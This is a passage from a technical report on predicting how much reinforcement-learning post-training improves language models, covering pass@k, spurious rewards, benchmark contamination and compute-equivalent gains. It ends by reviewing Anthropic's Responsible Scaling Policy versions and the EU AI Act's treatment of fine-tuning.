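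Two models can gain the same number of points and have very different slopes in Tan's law, because the slope, k, depends on the fraction of errors removed. Cutting an error rate of 90% by 10 points removes 11% of the errors, while cutting an error rate of 50% by 10 points removes 20%. This may help explain a result in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, which compares models with 1 and 4 billion parameters trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher on MATH both before and after RL, but its gain was no larger.

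The content of the pre-training data made more difference there. Pre-training the smaller model on an extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning substantially increased its gain from RL. Neither the chess law nor Tan's law has a term for data content, so a forecaster should not expect either to hold across base models with different data mixes.

### Testing checkpoints just before RL

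A laboratory that has already done SFT can test the resulting checkpoints directly, but Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that choosing the one with the highest score for RL is often a mistake. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours, and averaged results over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL (a correlation of about 0.66).

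Some ways of raising the SFT score did little for the final result, or made it worse:

- Repeating the same examples for eight passes gave a better score after SFT than two passes did, but a visibly worse one after RL.
- Training on the shortest examples raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, and led to a significantly lower score after RL.
- With Qwen3 models, more SFT examples substantially raised the score before RL and left the score after RL unchanged. When the team repeated the same data for more passes, the final score fell.

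Two other measurements, the loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k at a large k, gave better forecasts than the score before RL. They raised R² and the Spearman correlation by up to 0.5, though the average improvement should be smaller. As the team repeated the SFT data, the models' scores kept improving but their held-out loss began to rise, a sign that they were memorising the training examples. Models with a higher held-out loss then gained less from RL.

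An invented example shows why pass@k can be more informative than pass@1. Checkpoint A solves 40% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the others. Checkpoint B solves 80% of the problems, each in 40% of attempts. A has the higher pass@1, 40% to 32%. But GRPO learns from a problem only when some attempts succeed and others fail, so A's results give it no training signal. B's results on most problems are mixed, so RL could raise its pass@1 towards its pass@64 of 80%.

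Kang and colleagues suggest using held-out loss to reduce the number of candidate checkpoints. A developer can drop any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another. For example, if one checkpoint scores 40% with a loss of 0.50, the developer can drop a second that scores 38% with a loss of 0.55. The developer would keep a third that scores 43% with a loss of 0.60, because its score is better than the first's but its loss is worse. The comparison is most reliable between checkpoints trained on the same kind of examples, since a model trained on short solutions may have a high loss on long ones just because their style is unfamiliar.

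Pass@k also helps predict RL results for checkpoints from much earlier in training, since those with higher pass@k before RL scored higher afterwards. In *RL Excursions*, a one-billion-parameter model with only 4 billion tokens of pre-training improved from about 2% to 18% on school mathematics problems after RL. But for checkpoints with between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pre-training, runs with some random seeds did not improve at all, and the reported scores come from the runs that did. For a weak checkpoint, a forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that RL fails and the score it reaches if it succeeds.

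### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Using pass@k as a predictor assumes that RL mainly makes a model's occasional successes more frequent. The best-known evidence for this is from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at the same problems. The RL models did better with few attempts, but with enough attempts the base models often caught up and sometimes overtook them. On this view, RL sharpens the base model's distribution by moving probability towards solutions the model could already produce.

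A model can achieve a high pass@k without sound reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in some of the base models' successful attempts.

*RL Excursions* suggests that whether RL appears to sharpen or expand a model's abilities depends on the training that comes before it. When SFT came first, pass@32 rose sharply during SFT and then fell slightly during RL, while pass@1 kept rising. When RL started directly from a pre-training checkpoint, both measures rose. The paper attributes this difference to SFT having already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left little for the model to discover during RL. Conclusions about RL's effect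 can therefore depend on which checkpoint counts as the starting model.

The chess experiments support parts of both views. RL raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, and more pre-training often raised it by more than the same compute spent on RL. This agrees with Yue and colleagues. However, Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL had simply sharpened the model's choice of moves, which would mean

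π_RL(move) ∝ π_SFT(move)^α, with α above 1

Suppose three moves have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 2, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The formula never changes the order, so it doesn't allow the model to start preferring a move it had ranked low. It fitted the data only moderately well, and the best α varied widely between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

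A model will choose a move with a probability of 4% about once in 25 attempts. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of solving it in one attempt is 0.04³, or about 1 in 16,000. The model would almost certainly fail all 16 attempts in a pass@16 test, so the puzzle would look unsolvable. If RL then makes each move more likely, the puzzle can seem newly solvable, even though the model could already make each move. Some of the disagreement between the two sides may therefore come from how many attempts researchers allow.

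Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, provide the clearest evidence that models can gain new abilities through RL. As Qu describes the experiment, they taught models individual functions and kept all combinations of those functions out of the training data. The models then learned to combine the functions through RL and applied this skill in new settings.

The two views lead to different forecasts. If RL only sharpens abilities the model already has, the starting model's pass@k at a large k is a ceiling for pass@1 after RL, so an evaluator could estimate the most that RL would achieve by sampling the starting model many times. If RL can combine skills, that ceiling is too low, and a model that never solves a task might still learn to do so.

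### How rare successes limit RL

Even if RL can build new abilities, it needs some successes to learn from. Each training step in the chess runs used 256 puzzles with 8 attempts at each, for a total of 2,048 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a step produces about two successes. At 1 in a million, the model succeeds about once every 490 steps, and the longest runs, of 5,000 steps, would produce about ten successes. At 1 in a billion, a run of that length would most likely produce none.

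When the reward depends only on the final answer, the number of attempts needed for one success grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If each step is right 90% of the time and one mistake spoils the answer, the chance of a correct solution is 1 in 194 with 50 steps, 1 in 38,000 with 100 and 1 in 1.4 billion with 200.

This barrier depends on the starting model and can move suddenly. If more pre-training raised the reliability of each step from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing 200 steps would rise from 1 in 1.4 billion to about 1 in 28,500, which is high enough for a normal RL run to find some successes. A forecaster who had seen RL fail on several early checkpoints could easily, and wrongly, predict that it would fail on the next one. Developers can also lower the barrier by rewarding correct intermediate steps or by starting with easier problems.

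*RL Excursions* cites two theoretical papers from 2025 that argue for a minimum starting level: *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, and *The Coverage Principle*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues. According to Qu, the second shows that coverage, the probability that a model already gives to good responses, matters for later training in ways that pre-training loss alone doesn't capture. In the chess models, the two were closely related, with pre-training loss explaining 77% of the variation in pass@1 after SFT and 89% of the variation in pass@16. Loss may therefore have predicted the RL results so well because it was a good measure of coverage among models trained on the same games. It could be a worse measure among models trained on different data.

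### Predicting new combinations of skills

Qu proposes measuring two properties of the starting model. One is how often it produces complete solutions, estimated by pass@k. The other is whether it can carry out each skill that a solution requires when the prompt states which operation to perform. A task needs all of its skills, so the second score is the success rate on the weakest one. Together they give three predictions:

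- If the model has the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions, RL should make those solutions more frequent.
- If it has the skills but almost never combines them, RL will work only if it meets enough successes, and examples of combined solutions may help first.
- If it lacks a skill, it needs further training on that skill before RL.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu gave three small models different training before RL, then applied the same 150 steps of RL to each, with three seeds. The table shows pass@64 before RL and average pass@1 after it, on 150 held-out problems.

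| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 17.2% | 2.0 → 23.4% | 9.3 → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 45.2% | 63.3 → 97.9% | 7.3 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3 → 98.8% | 98.7 → 98.9% | 53.3 → 86.8% |

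Pass@64 before RL was a good predictor of whether RL would work at all. Of the nine models that started with a pass@64 of zero, eight stayed at zero. But it was a poor estimate of the upper limit on performance after RL, because in all ten cases where RL helped, pass@1 after RL was higher than pass@64 before it. One likely reason is that every problem here uses the same two operations, so a model that learns from the few problems it can solve also gets better at the rest. Problems in real mathematics have less in common, so pass@k may be a better estimate of the limit there.

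The skill measurement added little. Models trained on F and G separately performed both almost perfectly, yet two of the three gained nothing from RL. Models trained on F and 300 combined examples failed almost every isolated test of G, but used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved with RL. Two of the Qwen2.5 models had similar pass@64 scores, 9.3% and 7.3%, before RL. The one that failed the isolated test of G reached 39.9% after RL, and the one that passed it reached 31.1%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring skills improves a forecast based on pass@k. For now, the method is more useful for deciding what training to try when pass@k is zero.

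The exception in the table, Gemma trained on F and G separately, shows that a score of zero before RL doesn't rule out a gain. It solved none of the held-out problems in 64 attempts each. But Qu later found that, before RL, it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to build on. The held-out test consisted of 9,600 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, zero successes would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with a chance of up to 3/9,600, or about 1 in 3,200. At that upper limit, an RL run with 2,048 attempts per step, as in the chess runs, would produce a success about every two steps. To rule out a gain from RL, an evaluator therefore has to sample the model on problems like those RL would use, and make about as many attempts as the training run would.

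## Gains that fail to carry over to another model family

A developer planning RL on a new base model usually has to rely on published results from a different one. This is risky even when the models are similar, since the per-problem gains of the two models in Duan's study correlated at only 0.25. Models from different families also differ in their pre-training data, and a gain in one family may not appear in another at all. This was clearest in runs where the reward had little or nothing to do with the right answer.

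### Training on random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR set of mathematics problems. They varied only the rule that decided whether a response earned a reward of 1 or 0. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Responses that earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500, points |
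|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those that match a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that put something in a box for the final answer | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, two thirds of the 15.3 from correct rewards.

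The team then repeated the runs on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved clearly with every reward except the random one, which tended to help smaller models less. The two OLMo 2 models gained substantially only from correct rewards. With random, incorrect or format rewards, they stayed flat or got worse, and the Llama 3 models gained little or got worse. A forecaster who had seen only the Qwen2.5-Math results might have concluded that accurate labels hardly matter and predicted that Llama would gain 20 points from mostly wrong labels.

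Two published methods had the same problem. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains it on a single example. When Shao and colleagues tried both methods on all these models, the methods worked consistently on Qwen but often gave no gain elsewhere. The team did not search for the best settings for each model, so poor tuning may explain some of the failures.

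### Code reasoning and clipping

Shao and colleagues suggest that RL increased how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B used a method it already had. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (One table in the paper gives the second figure as 35.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) RL with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

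Writing code did not help the other model families. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B wrote code in 98% of its responses, and those responses were correct 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its responses without code. The Llama models that were checked wrote no code.

To test whether code caused the improvement, the team made each model start its response by saying it would solve the problem in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points to 64.4% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6 points.

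But more frequent code can't explain the whole gain. If every response had contained code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. When the team rewarded incorrect answers only if the response contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before.

GRPO scores each response relative to its group, so random rewards raise the probability of any given response as often as they lower it. Random rewards can still push a model in a consistent direction, which Shao and colleagues attribute to clipping. Clipping stops the updates from moving a token's probability further once it has changed too much. Their limits were 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, but one with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Over many updates,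 this difference favours whatever the model already tends to write.

Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. The comparison is imperfect, because some runs without clipping still reached high scores by chance, and the runs that avoided clipping by changing the batch size made only an eighth as many updates. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account, in which clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output, meaning how evenly the model spreads probability across possible outputs. The paper also notes that the problems it used for training don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. However, Qwen could still have seen the test questions.

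### Test questions in the pre-training data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested base models for memorization by giving them the first 60% of each question. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an easier competition than AIME) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
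| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only part of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pre-training data included many of these questions, probably with their solutions.

This is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains from random rewards. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each length. Correct rewards improved performance steadily. Random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable improvements at best, and a reward for any wrong answer made performance collapse.

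Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical ability, explains the original result. But their experiment changed the kind of problem as well as removing the contamination. The new problems were long calculations with answers to many decimal places, where writing code without running it is unlikely to help much, so the results also fit Shao's explanation. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in benchmark questions, which a model relying only on memorized answers could not do.

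A better test is to train on competition problems and score the model on new ones. In Shao's runs, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models' training data. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The test had 30 questions with 8 attempts each, and at such low scores the sampling error in a gain is about 2 points. These results rule out a gain as large as the one on MATH-500, but not a small one.

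### A baseline lowered by the chat template

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score of 49.4% seems low if the model had memorised so many of the questions. Wu and colleagues found a likely reason in the chat template, the standard text and markers that separate instructions, questions and replies in a chat model's input. Base models have not been instruction-tuned with this template, and it can lower their scores. The table shows MATH-500 scores when the model always picks its most probable next token.

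| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% |

Shao's starting score is close to the untrained model's score with the template. Adding the reported gain from training on random rewards gives 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. Training on correct rewards gives 78.5%, which is 29.1 points above Shao's starting score but only 6.3 points above the untrained model's score without the template. These comparisons are approximate because the two teams used different evaluation settings and a score near 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

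*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Shao's paper was also one of the seven that Chandak and colleagues examined for low baselines. In quite a few cases, they found that the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without any real improvement in capability.

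The low baseline therefore accounts for most of the gain's size. It also explains part of the difference between families, since the template lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by only 4.8 points. But it doesn't explain how random rewards restored the lost performance, because OLMo 2 7B also started low, at 9.0%, and barely improved with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math could already solve many of the problems when prompted differently, so training only had to bring back that behaviour.

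### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling memorised answers. As the model trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as a shortcut from the question to a memorised answer, which weakened the model's general ability to predict text.

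They traced the shortcut mainly to layers 18 to 20. On MATH-500 questions that they believed the model had memorised, accuracy rose from 78% before RL to 98% after. Restoring the original weights in part of those three layers lowered accuracy to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points gained.

A more selective test had a much smaller effect. The team built a detector for questions that seemed to trigger the shortcut, and suppressed 50 neurons in layer 19 only when the detector fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards, but with suppression the model got only 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which fits the evidence that those questions were not in Qwen's training data.

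Memory therefore seems to explain some of the gain, but 109 of the 128 improvements remained after the intervention. These 109 may depend on memories stored in other parts of the network, or they may have nothing to do with memory. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it counts every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, even one that the model got right only because it stopped making formatting mistakes.

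### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Shao and colleagues used only mathematics problems for training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether random rewards would still help with more varied prompts. They gave each response a random reward between 0 and 1 and compared a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts with a broad set of 10,000 prompts. The broad set came from ordinary chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and mixed mathematics, code and instruction following for OLMo 3.

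Training Qwen with random rewards on a narrow set of prompts improved its mathematics. Training it on a broad set barely improved its MATH score and lowered its AMC score. Clay and colleagues argue that, with narrow prompts, random rewards concentrate probability on what the model already tends to write, which helps if those responses are usually right. They argue that, with broad prompts, random rewards reinforce so many unrelated behaviours that the model's output becomes more random.

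The OLMo results support only part of this explanation. With the broad set, entropy rose sharply around step 400, and scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed. With the narrow set, entropy fell slightly, as the explanation predicts. But OLMo's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on MMLU and IFEval fell by only 2 or 3 points.

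A model that gets 86% of school problems right already favours correct answers, so the explanation seems to predict that random rewards would improve it. Clay and colleagues say the result depends on the base model's initial accuracy, but they don't report OLMo's accuracy on the 100 training prompts, which may have been much harder than GSM8K. Without that figure, a forecaster can't tell whether random rewards will help or harm a new model.

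The narrow set was also smaller than the broad one, so the model trained on each narrow prompt many more times. Training on 100 varied prompts and on 10,000 mathematics prompts would show whether subject or repetition matters more. The explanation also doesn't rule out contamination. Qwen may favour the right answers to these problems partly because its earlier training data included them.

### Controls a forecaster should ask for

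None of these studies fully explains the random-reward gains, but a forecaster can detect most such errors without knowing their cause. Two of the checks below require no extra training.

The evaluator can first look for the best prompt for the base model by testing the model with and without the chat template and with a few worked examples, then choosing the version that does best on a separate set of questions. The evaluator can then do the same for the trained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removing the template would have raised the baseline from about 50% to 72% and shown that random rewards added nothing beyond what a better prompt could achieve.

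Another check that needs no training is to test both models on questions written after the base model's training cut-off. This would have exposed the error, because the gains on AIME 2025 were small. AIME 2025 has only thirty questions, too few to measure a modest gain, so the evaluator should combine several recent competitions. If only older questions are available, the evaluator can give the base model part of each question and ask it to complete the rest, as Wu and colleagues did. This test should use the base model because post-training can hide evidence that the model saw the questions in training. Qwen3-14B's base model completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of the text, while its post-trained version completed only 7.4%.

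A run with random rewards, but the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps as the real run, shows how much of a gain appears without any information about the right answers. In Shao's experiment, subtracting the random-reward gain from the gain with correct rewards leaves 7.7 points, close to the 6.3 left after correcting the baseline. Both figures suggest that about a quarter of the reported 29.1 points came from learning which answers were right. Each of Shao's runs took about 24 hours on 8 GPUs, so this control would cost about $400 at $2 per GPU-hour.

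Subtracting the random-reward change from the real run's gain makes sense only when random rewards raise the score. If they lower it, as with OLMo 3 on GSM8K, subtraction would make the real run look better than it was. The most reassuring result is that random rewards leave the score unchanged. According to Clay and colleagues, the Olmo team found that random rewards did not inflate OLMo 3's scores, which makes OLMo 3 a better model than Qwen2.5-Math for testing new RL methods.

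A forecaster should ask for results from a second model family, ideally one with very different pre-training data. Adding another Qwen model would not have revealed the problem, because the template also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by many points, and that model had apparently seen many of the test questions. Training OLMo 2 with the same rewards produced a substantial gain only when the rewards were correct. If a recipe works in one family and fails in another, a forecast for a model from a third should include the possibility of no gain until a short trial on that model shows otherwise.

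## Allowing for later post-training in safety thresholds and legal rules

Post-training often continues after the tests used to decide whether to release a model. The developer may run more RL, and customers or people who download public weights may fine-tune the model. Suppose a developer worries about models that score 60% or more on a test of dangerous skills, and releases one that scores 35%. The developer is implicitly forecasting that later post-training will add less than 25 points.

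Developers and lawmakers have tried to allow for capability gains from later post-training with simple rules, many of them stated in terms of compute. The compute-based rules work only if post-training compute and capability are related in the way the rules assume.

### Converting a gain into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for gains on different tests. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a technique applied after pre-training. An evaluator calculates it in four steps:

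1. Measure the score S of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score S* of the same model with the technique added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the technique would score S*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step requires a curve that relates score to compute. With the saturating sigmoid used earlier, which has a floor F, a top T and a steepness b, the result is

gain = [ (S* − F)(T − S) / ((T − S*)(S − F)) ]^(1/b)

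The table applies this to three invented improvements of 20 points each, with F = 25% and T = 95%.

| Score before → after | Compute-equivalent gain, b = 1 | Compute-equivalent gain, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% → 46% | 30 | 874 |
| 40% → 60% | 3.7 | 13 |
| 70% → 90% | 7.2 | 52 |

The same 20-point gain can be equivalent to increasing compute less than fourfold or several hundredfold. The multiple is largest where extra compute barely raises the score, such as near the floor, near the top and on any test with a shallow curve. If a technique lifts the score above T, the limit of what extra compute can achieve, no multiple exists.

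### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work into steps), choosing between several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Prompting and scaffolding involve no training, so the paper's term "post-training enhancements" covers more than "post-training" does in this report. The table shows one or two examples of each type.

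| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Compute per answer, multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS (an agent that searches over possible actions) | Scaffolding | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 |
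| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Choosing solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Data | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Data | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

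Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They usually looked for a case in which a smaller model with a post-training technique beat a larger one without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the technique's gain. Toolformer, for example, used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and beat GPT-3, which used about 3.1 × 10²³, so they put its gain at "over 20". But the two models also differ in their pre-training data, which may explain part of the result.

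The method assumes that developers trained every model with the best balance of size and data. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, which was too few for the largest. A better-balanced model would have reached the same score with less compute, so some of the lower bounds may be too high. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that correcting this balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models.

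Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in their individual estimates and more in the overall pattern. When they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller. One estimate for LATS, a gain of about 400 on a question-answering test, came from a line through two points.

Epoch AI's rough factor of ten for reasoning training, described earlier, is a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, but the gain depends on the test. In Olmo 3, the RL stage raised the 32B model's IFEval score by 8.4 points and its MMLU score by 0.2, so the compute-equivalent gain on MMLU must have been close to 1. InstructGPT got worse at translation and reading comprehension after post-training, so its gain on those tasks was below 1. Because the gain varies this much between skills, a safety forecast needs the multiple for the dangerous skill in question.

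### Anthropic's early retesting rules

Anthropic built a forecast of this kind into version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy dated 19 September 2023. It committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Effective compute counts training operations and adjusts for better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A developer that doubles its training compute and uses methods eight months newer has therefore roughly quadrupled its effective compute, which would trigger a new test.

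Version 1.0 also allowed for later post-training in two ways. A model counted as dangerous if it could reach the threshold with extra techniques that cost less than 1% as much as its training. And Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger early, leaving a "safety buffer" equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

On the invented sigmoid with b = 1, a model that scores 35% has exactly one-sixth the effective compute of one that scores 60%. If the developer then quadruples effective compute before the next test, the score rises to 53% and the buffer shrinks to a factor of 1.5. Even without that extra training, a new technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would raise the score from 35% to 69%. Most of the techniques in Davidson's survey would have used up nearly all of a sixfold buffer, and several would have exceeded it. The buffer is safer than this suggests if the tests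 already use the best available techniques, because it then has to cover only techniques that nobody has applied yet.

The 1% allowance was reasonable in 2023, when most fine-tuning used less than that, and it may still be reasonable for estimating what a thief with a small budget could do. It is a poor guide to what a large developer might do, because RL runs are now much larger.

The scoring of Anthropic's autonomy tests also included a forecast. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that a 10% success rate could "likely be easily improved". This fits the evidence that RL makes occasional successes more frequent. But a model with a 10% success rate fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, so the result on a single task could easily miss this ability. Even a score of zero doesn't rule out a large gain from RL, as Gemma's result in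 Qu's experiment showed.

### From a multiple to the calendar

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the 1% allowance and the sixfold buffer. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. In its public update log entry for that month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n sampling and chain-of-thought prompting, though it judged the risk low that it had substantially underestimated its models.

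Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment when either of two conditions held:

- The model showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It also had to include informal forecasts of how much the scores would rise before the next round through further training and better techniques. Anthropic cautioned that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

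A fixed interval works if post-training improves at a fairly steady rate. Ho and colleagues found that six months of better pre-training methods multiply effective compute by about 1.7, but they deliberately left out post-training, which has improved unevenly. Compute for reasoning training would grow about thirtyfold in six months at the rate Epoch AI cites, which is tenfold every four months. During such growth, effective compute could increase far more than fourfold in six months.

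Still, a date is easy to check, and a developer can't postpone a test by claiming that its latest fine-tuning made little difference. The rule also covers prompts and scaffolds, which add nothing to training compute. But a major advance in the first month may go untested for another five unless someone decides to test early. Version 2.2 let the official responsible for the policy order an assessment at any time.

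### What version 3 does instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, has neither the fourfold trigger nor the six-month one. The fourfold figure appears only in the policy's history of changes.

| Version | In force from | What prompts a new assessment | Allowance for later post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, and every three months | Techniques costing under 1% of training, plus a sixfold buffer |
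| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Headroom for widely accessible techniques, and informal forecasts |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a published discussion when a new public model is "significantly more capable" | No fixed figure |

A Risk Report sets out the evidence about Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, along with the company's safeguards and its judgement of the remaining risk. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model falls within the policy's scope, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of that model. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic kept the three-to-six-month schedule and committed to publish an analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

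The consequences of a bad result changed too. Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under version 3.0, its commitments to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

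The "significantly more capable" standard doesn't depend on any particular relation between compute and capability. It covers a technique that greatly improves a new model with little compute, but not a compute-heavy run that achieves little. This is an advantage because compute-equivalent gains vary so widely. However, Anthropic decides what is significant, and outsiders have no number to check that decision against. The between-report commitment for public models also applies only when the company deploys a new one, so a better scaffold for a model already in use would apparently not be covered until the next Risk Report, up to six months later.

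### The European Union's one-third criterion

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to produce, among other things, technical documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 explain when a company that fine-tunes another company's model also becomes a provider.

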